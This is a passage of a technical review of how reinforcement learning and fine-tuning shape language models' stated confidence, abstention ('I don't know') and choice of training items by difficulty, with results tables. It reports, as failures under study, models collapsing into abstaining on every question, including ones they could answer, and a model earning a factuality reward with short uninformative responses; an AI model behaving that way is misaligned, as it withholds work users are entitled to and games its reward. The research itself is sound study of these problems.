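| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
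| Wang, Luo and colleagues, Qwen3 8B, mathematics | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

In every row, the correctness reward lowered ECE on tests like the training data, where accuracy rose, and raised it on other tests, where accuracy rose less or fell. RLCR consistently gave a lower ECE on both kinds of test, but its ECE of 0.20 to 0.31 on unfamiliar tests is still large.

The improvement comes mainly from the reward. RLCR also has the model analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Adding an instruction to do this to the model trained with the correctness reward lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

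All these models are small. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it is hard to tell from public evidence how far the most capable models share the problem.

### What happens on hard questions?

Ma and colleagues report results for five mathematics benchmarks of very different difficulty, again with Qwen3 8B and stated confidence.

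| Benchmark | Accuracy before RL | ECE before RL | Accuracy, correctness reward | ECE, correctness reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 82.8% | 0.115 | 88.0% | 0.105 | 90.2% | 0.051 |
| AMC 2023 | 61.8% | 0.370 | 72.0% | 0.277 | 75.0% | 0.143 |
| AMC 2024 | 43.3% | 0.492 | 58.9% | 0.370 | 60.5% | 0.132 |
| AIME 2024 | 25.8% | 0.534 | 40.0% | 0.515 | 32.8% | 0.224 |
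| AIME 2025 | 18.3% | 0.665 | 28.3% | 0.593 | 24.1% | 0.134 |

Without a calibration reward, calibration error grew steadily with difficulty, as expected of a model that is about equally sure of everything. RLCR made the largest difference on the harder tests. But a benchmark is only a rough measure of difficulty, because it mixes items the model knows, is unsure of and fails, and these averages don't separate them.

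RLCR also lowered accuracy on the two hardest tests. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so a gap of a few points there could be chance, but accuracy on a set of recent programming problems also fell, from 32.0% to 26.7%. The reward may contribute to this. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q², a difference of 2q. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns only 0.2 more than a wrong one, so the incentive to solve a problem is weakest when the model is least confident.

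Another possible cause is that RLCR applies a single advantage to the whole rollout. When every rollout in a group is wrong, the least confident one gets a positive advantage, so training reinforces its faulty reasoning along with its lower confidence. Ma and colleagues avoid this with DCPO, which updates the reasoning based on correctness and the confidence statement based on calibration. The confidence target mixes the group's pass rate with the rollout's own correctness.

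DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.128 over the five benchmarks, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. Using the pass rate alone as the target worked well on MATH-500, with an ECE of 0.038, but badly on AIME 2025, with an ECE of 0.433. DCPO may not always be more accurate than RLCR, since it scored slightly lower (64.7% compared with 65.3%) in Wang, Luo and colleagues' own mathematics tests.

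Lee and Lee tried to reduce the overconfidence that remains on unfamiliar tests. Their method, RL-ARC, has the model state a second confidence, r, in its reasoning. It adds a penalty proportional to (q − r)² when the answer is right and to r² when it is wrong. RL-ARC lowered ECE on these tests from 0.20–0.28 under RLCR to 0.16–0.19 and slightly raised accuracy.

Some of that gain may come from a general push toward caution, because the extra terms move the best value of q below the true success rate. For example, if both terms had a weight of 1, a model that was right half the time would score best by stating 40% confidence. That helps a model that is overconfident on new tasks but would make a well-calibrated one underconfident.

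Using rewards to train a model's confidence can also push that confidence toward 0% or 100%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) applies a Brier reward at each step of an agent's task and adds a bonus of 4q(1 − q), which is highest when the confidence q is 50% and zero when it is 0% or 100%. The bonus keeps confidence away from the extremes but makes it somewhat worse at ranking successes above failures.

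### Confidence levels that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model produces. Wang, Luo and colleagues sampled responses from three models before calibration training and found that fewer than 5% stated a confidence below 50%, even though many of the responses were wrong. RLCR lowered the expected calibration error of Qwen3 8B, but the model still used only a few different confidence values for each question. After training, its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a harder benchmark, than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

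Their remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of SFT before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each training question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target:

target = 0.5 × pass rate + 0.5 × c

If the model solves a question 30% of the time, its correct responses get a confidence target of 65% and its wrong ones 15%. The targets average 30% across all responses, so they stay calibrated for the question as a whole while separating right responses from wrong ones. The model learns the confidence statement from every response but the reasoning only from correct ones.

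Under this formula, a target is 0 or 1 only if the model failed a question in all 50 attempts or solved it in all 50. Such targets made up 61% of the raw data, and training on that mix would have taught the model to state mostly 0% or 100% confidence. The researchers therefore drew the same number of responses for each target value, which shifted most of the training to uncertain items.

Starting RLCR from this model lowered the ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tests, and accuracy rose by nearly two points on both. The SFT stage improved calibration about as much without balanced targets. Balancing them mainly widened the range of confidence values the model used, which gave reinforcement learning more values to choose between.

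## Should a model be taught to say "I don't know" on the questions it fails?

A model can state its confidence and leave the user to decide which answers to trust, or it can make that decision itself by abstaining when its chance of being right falls below a threshold. That threshold depends on how training scores a right answer, a wrong answer and an "I don't know".

### When guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing because the tests developers care about reward it. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can only raise a model's score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined give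 no credit for abstaining.

The same arithmetic applies to rewards in training. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns a, and a wrong answer earns −w. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − w(1 − p) on average, which beats abstaining when

p > (a + w) / (1 + w)

With rewards of +1, 0 and 0, the threshold is zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. With +1, 0 and −1, it is one half. To set a threshold of t while abstentions earn 0, the penalty for an error has to be t/(1 − t), which is 3 points for a threshold of 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, which is a slip.)

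Kalai and colleagues propose writing the threshold and the penalty into each test question. A model could then answer a question at a threshold of 50% and decline the same question at 90%. Most training methods fix one threshold in advance, often without stating it.

### Labelling the failed questions

R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the standard supervised method. In the versions that later studies tested, the developer samples the model's answers to each training question, changes the label to "I don't know" on the questions the model fails, and then runs ordinary SFT. The studies differ on what counts as failing. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) relabelled a question only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, while *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) relabelled every question that the base model got wrong.

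*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tries to make this less crude by grading how strongly the model trains on each fact. Llama 3.2 3B answers every training question five times, each time after three different solved examples. The share of correct answers is the knowledge score, and it sets the weight of the question in the SFT loss:

weight = (5 × knowledge score + 1) / 6

A fact that the model gets right all five times has a weight of 1, and one that it always misses has a weight of 1/6. The training target takes only two forms. If all five answers are wrong, the target is the correct answer followed by a special token that means "I don't know". If at least one is right, the target is the correct answer alone.

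The study reports how often the trained model attached the token to a right answer and how often the token was justified. It does not report the share of wrong answers that carried the token, but readers can calculate it from these two figures and the model's accuracy.

| Test | Method | Right answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% |
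| HaluEval (general questions) | Knowledge-weighted | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA (medicine) | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% |
| MedQA (medicine) | Knowledge-weighted | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% |
| SciQ (science) | Knowledge-weighted | 4% | 22% |

The knowledge-weighted model raised far fewer false alarms, but it also missed many more errors. On MedQA it was clearly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the other two tests, much of the difference may just come from using the token less.

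Still, the weighting about halved the share of right answers that the model flagged. When every fact had the same weight, the model flagged 22% of its right answers on HaluEval and 42% on MedQA. Giving unknown facts less weight may also limit the damage they do in ordinary SFT. With the weighting but without the token, accuracy averaged 39.2% over the three tests, compared with 38.0% for ordinary SFT.

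Putting the token at the end of the answer worked better than replacing the whole answer with it. The model then produces an answer before judging that answer, and a developer can switch the token off to get an ordinary question-answering model.

### Rewarding abstention directly

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain without a label for each question saying whether the model knows the answer. TruthRL scores a right answer +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and uses GRPO to train the model on these rewards. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on CRAG, a set of factual questions. When the model answered from memory, wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, while right answers fell only from 40.1% to 38.7%. With R-Tuning, by comparison, the model gave 39.5% wrong answers and 25.8% right ones.

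They also varied the reward for abstaining, this time giving the model retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold it implies | Right | Abstaining | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 15.4% | 26.9% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for abstaining. But they score each model by its right answers minus its wrong ones, which is what a reward of zero trains it to maximise. If the score subtracts three points for each error instead of one, the model trained with a reward of +0.5 scores higher. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so rewards of +1 for a right answer, +0.5 for abstaining and −1 for an error have the same effect as +1, 0 and −3. Choosing the reward for abstaining therefore means deciding how bad an error is, and no value suits every use.

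Small changes in the reward for abstaining can greatly change how often a weak model abstains. Jha and colleagues trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Granite 3.3 2B abstained on 0% of questions when the reward was −0.5, 7% at −0.25, 78% at 0 and 100% at 0.3. At the same rewards, Qwen3 4B abstained on 0%, 6.5%, 16% and 41%.

These four rewards imply thresholds of 25%, 37.5%, 50% and 65%, which help explain the jump because Granite got about 47% of the questions right before training. A model that can't tell which questions it will get right should answer everything while the threshold is below its average accuracy and nothing once it is above. Granite came close to this, but at a reward of 0 it was right on about 70% of the questions it still attempted, so it had some ability to choose which ones to answer. Qwen's more gradual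 change suggests it could choose better. The test had only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

### How training collapses into abstention

Rewards like TruthRL's can make even larger models abstain too often. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used them to train Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. Early in training, abstention rose quickly while accuracy fell, and in the worst run the model eventually abstained on every question. Its responses then all earned the same reward, which left GRPO with no signal to correct the problem.

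Gao and colleagues trace the collapse to the mix of rollouts early in training. Most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. An abstention always scores above the average of such a group, so training keeps making abstention more likely, including on questions the model could learn to answer.

Training can make a model more likely to abstain even on a question it sometimes answers correctly. Suppose a group has 2 right answers, 4 wrong ones and 2 abstentions, with rewards of 1, −1 and 0 respectively. The mean reward is (2 − 4 + 0)/8 = −0.25, so a right answer is 1.25 above the mean, an abstention is 0.25 above it, and a wrong answer is 0.75 below it. Training therefore makes both right answers and abstentions more likely. An abstention's reward is above the mean whenever a group has more wrong answers than right ones.

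In one sense the reward is working as designed. Only a third of the attempts in this group were right, and abstaining has the higher expected reward when the chance of success is below one half. But this assumes that the chance is fixed, when training could still raise it. Training the same model with a simple reward for right answers raised its share of correct answers on NaturalQuestions from 38.7% to 56.3%. A model that learns to abstain early misses some of that improvement.

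KARL changes the reward according to whether any rollout in the group is right. If at least one is right, right answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. In the example, the mean reward becomes (2 − 4 − 2)/8 = −0.5. A right answer is 1.5 above the mean and an abstention is 0.5 below it, so training discourages abstaining on this question.

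This also lowers the threshold for answering. Suppose seven of a group's eight rollouts attempt an answer, and any attempt has probability p of being right. If the eighth abstains, it earns +1 only if the other seven are all wrong, which has probability (1 − p)⁷. If it answers, it earns +1 with probability p. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, answering is better when p > (1 − p)⁷, or above about 20%. With groups of four the threshold is about 32%, which fits KARL's higher abstention rate with groups of four (56.8% of questions) than with groups of eight (40.6%). KARL therefore differs from TruthRL partly in how much risk it accepts, and that risk depends partly on group size, which developers usually choose for other reasons.

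### Why KARL trains in two stages

Under the new reward, abstaining still earns more than a wrong answer in groups with no right answers. When Gao and colleagues used this reward from the start, the model got 36.0% of the questions right, less than before training.

Training therefore begins with a stage in which half the questions use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, wrong answers and abstentions score the same, so a group containing only these can't push the model toward abstaining. The other half use the KARL reward, which keeps some abstentions in the model's rollouts. In the second stage, every question uses the KARL reward, and the remaining errors tend to turn into abstentions.

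Both parts of the first stage matter. With the simple reward on every question, the model stopped abstaining and did not start again in the second stage, because reinforcement learning can't reward an abstention that never appears. When the first stage took up all of training, the model got 50.6% right, abstained on 18.0% and got 31.4% wrong.

### How well the methods work

Gao and colleagues compared the methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using NaturalQuestions as the training data for each. They also tested the trained models on TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and ARC-Challenge. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

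| Method | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | BioASQ | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 71.6 / 1.3 / 27.1 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
| R-Tuning | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 55.4 / 35.9 / 8.7 | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 76.8 / 0 / 23.2 | 66.0 / 0 / 34.0 | 82.4 / 0 / 17.6 |
| TruthRL | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 61.4 / 32.3 / 6.3 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
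| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 67.9 / 23.5 / 8.6 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

R-Tuning did badly on NaturalQuestions, where it attempted 43% of the questions and got 57% of those right. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward attempted all of them and got 56% right. R-Tuning's abstentions therefore made its answers almost no more reliable than those of a model that never abstains.

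The choice among the other three depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the good a right answer does. On NaturalQuestions, the right-or-wrong reward is best when that ratio is below about 0.5, KARL is best between about 0.5 and 1.5, and TruthRL is best above that. A medical service might therefore prefer TruthRL, even though KARL has the better balance overall.

Gao and colleagues stress that KARL raised accuracy by 4 points over prompting and cut wrong answers by 38.6 points. That is a good result, but the right-or-wrong reward raised accuracy by 17.6 points, so KARL's model presumably abstains on many questions it could have learned to answer correctly.

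The comparison may also slightly understate TruthRL's performance. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, training on CRAG barely changed accuracy on NaturalQuestions (from 43.9% to 43.8%), whereas in this comparison TruthRL lost 3.8 points. Results on Qwen2.5 7B were worse for every method that teaches abstention. TruthRL abstained on 83.0% of NaturalQuestions and R-Tuning on 87.4%. KARL abstained on 49.5% and answered 26.3% correctly, slightly more than the 23.0% from prompting.

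### Abstaining as good as being right

A developer can go further and reward an abstention as much as a right answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, with a method they call binary retrieval-augmented reward. A second model compares each response with documents from the web. The response earns 1 if the second model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1.

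By the formula above, the threshold is 100%, and a model optimised only for this reward would never answer. A penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, wrongly 60% of the time and abstains 10% of the time. The model can get the full reward with the least drift by removing the wrong answers and keeping correct answers and abstentions in their original proportion, which gives 75% correct answers and 25% abstentions. In practice the model has to generalise to new questions, so the result is less exact.

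The method worked fairly well on Qwen3 8B. On PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model abstained on 55.2% of questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When the instructions required a best guess on every question, accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had left the model's knowledge intact and changed only when the model used it.

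The balance depends on the strength of the penalty. When Chen and colleagues made the penalty too weak, the model earned its reward with short, uninformative responses. The method also relies on a starting model that already abstains sometimes.

### Uncertain items and confident mistakes

Labels work worst on questions the model gets right only some of the time, because neither "I don't know" nor the correct answer describes the model's partial knowledge. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time, the label "I don't know" trains it to withhold an answer that is often right, while labeling the question with the correct answer trains it to state as fact something it usually gets wrong.

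Chance also affects which of these questions get the "I don't know" token. The knowledge-weighted method samples five answers per question, so a question that the model gets right 20% of the time will fail all five and get the token about a third of the time. Wei and colleagues tried adding a fixed list of failed questions to TruthRL, with a reward of +1 for abstaining on them. The results got slightly worse, probably because the list wasn't updated as the model learned during training.

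Reinforcement learning handles uncertain items better because it can compare the model's current success rate with an intermediate threshold. But the model must still either answer or abstain. Near the threshold, an answer with an accurate confidence level would tell the user more than an abstention or a bare answer, and a calibration reward can train the model to state its confidence accurately.

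Confident mistakes pose the opposite problem. If all eight rollouts give the same wrong answer, a heavier penalty for errors doesn't help, because the group contains no abstention for GRPO to reinforce. Jha and colleagues saw this on open-ended mathematics problems, where Granite almost never abstained before training and never abstained after reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining.

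They got around this by first teaching the model to say "I don't know" with a round of SFT. In one version they attached the phrase to a random 30% of questions, and in another to the questions the model had failed. After reinforcement learning, the model that started from random labels got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong. The model that started from failed questions got 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues think that labelling the failed questions did too much damage, since that model abstained about 60% of the time after SFT. But on the medical questions, labelling the failed ones gave more right answers (47% compared with 39%), so the evidence for random labels is weak.

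Even when training includes abstentions, the model needs some internal sign that a confident answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues found that this sign is weaker for confident mistakes than for scattered errors. TruthRL still reduced wrong answers among the responses in which the model was most confident, so training can prevent some of these mistakes.

### Does abstention follow knowledge or the look of the question?

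A model could learn to say "I don't know" based on a judgment of what it knows, or it could learn which kinds of question tend to have that answer. Either would reduce errors on questions like those in the training data, so the difference shows up mainly on tests with other kinds of questions.

R-Tuning seems to teach a model to abstain based heavily on how a question looks, even when the model could answer it. In Gao and colleagues' tests, a model trained with R-Tuning abstained on 87.8% of ARC-Challenge, although the same model had answered 81.7% of those questions correctly before training. Wei and colleagues found that an R-Tuned model abstained on 91.3% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems of which the original model solved 83.0%. Yet on questions that ask the model to compare two named things, such as which is larger, it abstained on only 5.8% and got 43.7% wrong.

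TruthRL and KARL transfer better. TruthRL abstained on 2.7% of GSM8K problems and solved 84.6%. But in Gao and colleagues' version, it lost almost 17 points of accuracy on BioASQ and 11 on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks. KARL lost less than 2 points on BBH and gained about 2 on BioASQ.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* provides more direct evidence. The researchers also calculated knowledge scores for the test questions, and the trained model used its "I don't know" token less as the score rose. When they added a passage with the relevant facts to the prompt, the share of right answers on HaluEval that carried a needless token fell from 11.4% to 3.5%. The questions were unchanged, so the model must have been responding to something besides their wording. However, the token's precision as a sign of an error also fell, from 92.1% to 68.6%.

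Familiarity with the subject may explain part of this. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist and finds that they behave much as they do on rare ones. A model that relies on familiarity would rightly decline a question about an obscure person it knows nothing about. But it might also decline a question about an obscure person when it knows the answer, or invent a missing detail about a famous one. To separate familiarity from knowledge, researchers would need to compare models' responses to questions about known and unknown facts on the same subjects. Questions that nobody could answer test a different ability, since a model can learn to spot a false premise without knowing the limits of its own knowledge.

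### How many failed questions should the training data contain?

Gao and colleagues tested this by training KARL on question sets of different difficulty. They sampled ten answers to each question from the original model and built an easy set, with about 90% of answers right, and a hard set, with about 10% right. In the standard set, about 40% were right.

| Training questions | Right | Abstaining | Wrong |
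|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 48.5% | 0.5% | 51.0% |
| Standard | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Hard | 43.0% | 38.6% | 18.4% |

After training on easy questions, the model almost never abstained, because nearly every group contained a right answer and so the reward penalized abstaining. Removing all the questions the model fails, to avoid teaching it false claims, also removes the only questions on which it could learn to abstain.

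The hard set worked about as well as the standard one, so a large share of failed questions did no harm in this method. A large share is riskier in SFT, where each "I don't know" label pushes the model toward abstaining and nothing penalizes needless abstention. Jha and colleagues suggest limiting these labels to about 20–30% of the data, but they haven't tested that limit with labels on failed questions.

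## Which difficulty gives reinforcement learning the most to learn from?

With an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, GRPO learns only from questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and some of these contribute much more than others. Questions the model always solves or always fails provide no training signal under that reward, though the ones it always fails can become useful if the reward also scores abstention.

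### Why the signal peaks at a pass rate of one half

Suppose a model solves an item with probability p, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is p, so a correct rollout is 1 − p above the mean and a wrong one is p below it. Correct rollouts occur with probability p and pull the model toward them with a total weight of p × (1 − p). Wrong rollouts push it away with a total weight of (1 − p) × p, which is the same amount. Before any further scaling, this gives

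average update = p(1 − p) × (direction that favours correct rollouts − direction that favours wrong ones)

The factor p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward. It is highest at a pass rate of one half, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero at pass rates of 0 and 1.

GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, √(p(1 − p)), which leaves a factor of √(p(1 − p)). An item with a 10% pass rate has 36% of the weight of a 50% item before this division and 60% after it. The division therefore raises the relative weight of very easy and very hard items, but items with a 50% pass rate still have the most weight.

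Some developers move the peak towards harder items. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a small reasoning model from the company Zyphra. For most of its reinforcement learning, the developers divided by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. The factor then becomes 1 − p, which grows as items get harder.

The chance that a group of 8 is mixed, with both right and wrong rollouts, is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

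| Pass rate | Chance that a group of 8 is mixed | Weight with no division | Divided by the standard deviation | Divided by the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 57% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 99% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 57% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 98% | 15% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

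The three columns of weights assume very large groups. In practice, when dividing by the mean, the model learns little from an item it solves 2% of the time, because most groups contain no correct rollout. With groups of 16, the size Zyphra used, the average weight is (1 − p) − (1 − p)¹⁶, which is highest at a pass rate p of about 17%.

The size of an update depends on more than pass rate, and a large update isn't necessarily a useful one. In *Train at the Moving Edge*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the updates from individual items and found that they were largest at intermediate difficulty, as expected. But among items of similar difficulty, updates were larger when the model was less certain about which tokens to write. Prioritizing the items with greater uncertainty also led to higher accuracy for the same number of rollouts.

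Hard problems can also be slow to learn even when the model sometimes solves them. An earlier study had called some of these problems unlearnable. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, repeated the experiment on a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found that it did improve on them, at a little over a third of the rate for problems the earlier study had called learnable. The original explanation was that updates from different "unlearnable" problems agree less with one another than updates from easy problems do. This lower agreement seems to be partly an artefact of estimating each problem's update from fewer correct solutions. With equal numbers of correct solutions per problem, the gap in agreement shrank from a factor of 2.3 to 1.5.

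### Keeping uncertain items in the batch

The way to select uncertain items that takes the least compute is to test the model once before training and discard everything it always solves or always fails. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, selects items during training instead, using a method called dynamic sampling. The model attempts more items than the batch needs, and only those it solves on some attempts and fails on others go into the update, so each step has a full batch of useful items.

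The model still has to generate the rollouts that dynamic sampling throws away. *Train Less, Learn More* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35% of questions gave no signal in training runs with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At 35%, filling a batch takes about 1.5 times as many questions (1/(1 − 0.35)).

Wu, Lu and colleagues compared dynamic sampling, a one-time filter and GRESO, which skips items whose recent groups were all correct or all wrong. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. GRESO and the one-time filter used the same number of rollouts.

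| Model | Dynamic sampling | One-time filter | GRESO | Rollouts, dynamic sampling | Rollouts, each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 48.4 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 7.6 million | 3.3 million |
| Qwen 1.5B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 60.9 | 50.4 | 59.4 | 2.4 million | 1.6 million |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.1 | 24.5 | 33.9 | 11.4 million | 5.9 million |
| Qwen3 4B Base | 54.1 | 50.7 | 54.2 | 3.0 million | 1.6 million |
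| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 57.8 | 51.6 | 58.6 | 13.1 million | 6.3 million |

The one-time filter scored 1.5 to 10.5 points below dynamic sampling. A likely reason is that its labels went out of date, since a large share of items changed from useful to useless or the reverse between steps 500 and 1,000 of a training run. The smaller number of rollouts can't be the main reason, because GRESO had the same budget and stayed within 1.5 points of dynamic sampling or beat it.

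Even GRESO relies on results from earlier versions of the model. Wu, Lu and colleagues therefore developed HIVE, which adds a quick check of how uncertain the current model is about the wording of each candidate question and keeps the half it is most uncertain about. HIVE scored about as well as dynamic sampling or better, with 1.6 to 3.4 times fewer rollouts.

Washbourne and colleagues at Zyphra combined several of these approaches. The first stage of reinforcement learning used 84,604 items with pass rates of at most 75%, most of them much lower, and dynamic sampling removed groups that gave no learning signal. The next stage used 400 programs that generate puzzles at adjustable difficulty. The team first set each program to a difficulty at which the model solved about half the puzzles. They then raised the difficulty when more than 70% of a group succeeded and lowered it when none did.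 They did not test these choices separately, so it is unclear how much selecting for difficulty contributed to the model's strong results in mathematics.

All these filters depend on pass rates estimated from a few rollouts. Chakma and colleagues tested how well the resulting difficulty labels reproduce by labelling 1,023 mathematics problems twice, with a pass rate of 10% as the cutoff for "hard". They measured agreement as the number of problems labelled hard in both rounds divided by the number labelled hard in at least one. With 8 to 16 rollouts per problem, agreement was only 0.63–0.73, and they project that reaching 0.90 would take about 242 rollouts per problem. Most of the disagreement came from problems near the cutoff.

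The labels are riskiest when they remove a problem permanently. The model earned no reward on 218 problems during training, so they were excluded, but it solved 116 of them at least once in a later test with 128 attempts per problem. Dynamic sampling makes similar mistakes, but it can include a problem again at a later step.

### Getting a signal from nearly solved items

As a model improves, it solves more of its training problems almost every time, and finding harder ones takes more effort. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) reused the old problems. They looked for a rare wrong solution to each one, kept only its beginning, and trained the model to continue from there. The model might solve the original problem 95% of the time but only half the time after a misleading start, so its groups of attempts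 again contain a mix of right and wrong answers.

They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that already solved 82.6% of its training problems. Of 7,500 problems, it solved 2,455 in all 128 attempts and another 2,147 in 121 to 127 attempts. For each of the 2,147, they took one wrong solution, cut it at nine lengths, and chose the cut that brought the pass rate closest to 50%.

| Training problems | Average score on five mathematics benchmarks |
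|---|---|
| No further training | 40.6 |
| All 7,500 | 40.9 |
| The 2,147 nearly solved problems, unchanged | 40.7 |
| The same 2,147, each with a wrong beginning | 44.5 |
| 2,147 new problems with pass rates near 50% | 44.0 |
| The 2,898 problems solved in at most 120 of 128 attempts | 41.7 |

Training on the wrong beginnings helped about as much as training on a new set of uncertain problems, and it also made the model better at recovering from mistakes. Starting from the first 30% of a wrong solution lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. But the model also benefited less from a good start. The first 30% of a correct solution raised its accuracy by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original model, so it seems to have become more inclined to abandon any line of reasoning, including a correct one.

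The last row of the table is surprising because those problems include the uncertain items in the original data, yet they added only 1.1 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that many of these problems soon became nearly solved too. The group also mixes very different pass rates and includes any problems the model never solved. Excluding nearly solved problems was a poor way to choose training problems in this experiment.

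### How much does the exact pass rate matter?

The same experiment gives a clean test of the target pass rate, because the researchers could change the difficulty without changing the problems. When they chose beginnings that brought the pass rate near 25%, 50% or 75%, the model averaged 44.2, 44.5 and 43.9, respectively. Cutting every wrong solution in half gave 44.3. The theoretical peak at 50% is therefore a reasonable guide, but missing it by 25 percentage points lowered the average by at most 0.6 points. That fits the square-root weighting, which falls only from 0.50 to 0.43 over that range.

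In most other tests, the middle of the difficulty range also worked best. *Beyond Normalization* (2026) cites two studies in which training on items with pass rates near 50% made reinforcement learning more efficient. But most comparisons of difficulty bands also change the items themselves, and sometimes the number of items.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared three bands in *QUBRIC*, using open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer. Another model graded each response against a rubric, a list of pass-or-fail criteria. For a question about a trading program that does well on past data but loses money in live trading, one criterion was that the response identify information from the future leaking into the training data. The pass rate therefore measures success on criteria like these. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 32B on questions from each band and tested it on difficult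 prompts, creative writing and legal reasoning.

| Pass rates kept | Training questions | Difficult prompts | Creative writing | Legal reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | none | 68.6 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| 10–30% | 3,500 | 69.9 | 35.1 | 41.7 |
| 20–50% | 8,000 | **71.2** | **39.5** | 41.3 |
| 40–60% | 7,600 | 70.3 | 37.1 | **42.9** |

The 20–50% band was best on two of the three tests. The 10–30% band had fewer than half as many questions, so its lower scores may reflect the amount of data as much as the difficulty. The other two bands had almost equal amounts of data, but their difficulty ranges overlap and their scores differ by only 0.9 to 2.4 points.

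Training without a filter made a bigger difference, lowering the score on difficult prompts from 76.5 to 69.7 and on creative writing from 58.9 to 56.1. (These scores are higher than those in the table because a different model judged the responses.) Some of the filter's benefit may come from quality control. When a rewritten question refers to a document that doesn't exist, every response fails, so a filter on pass rates removes broken questions along with hard ones.

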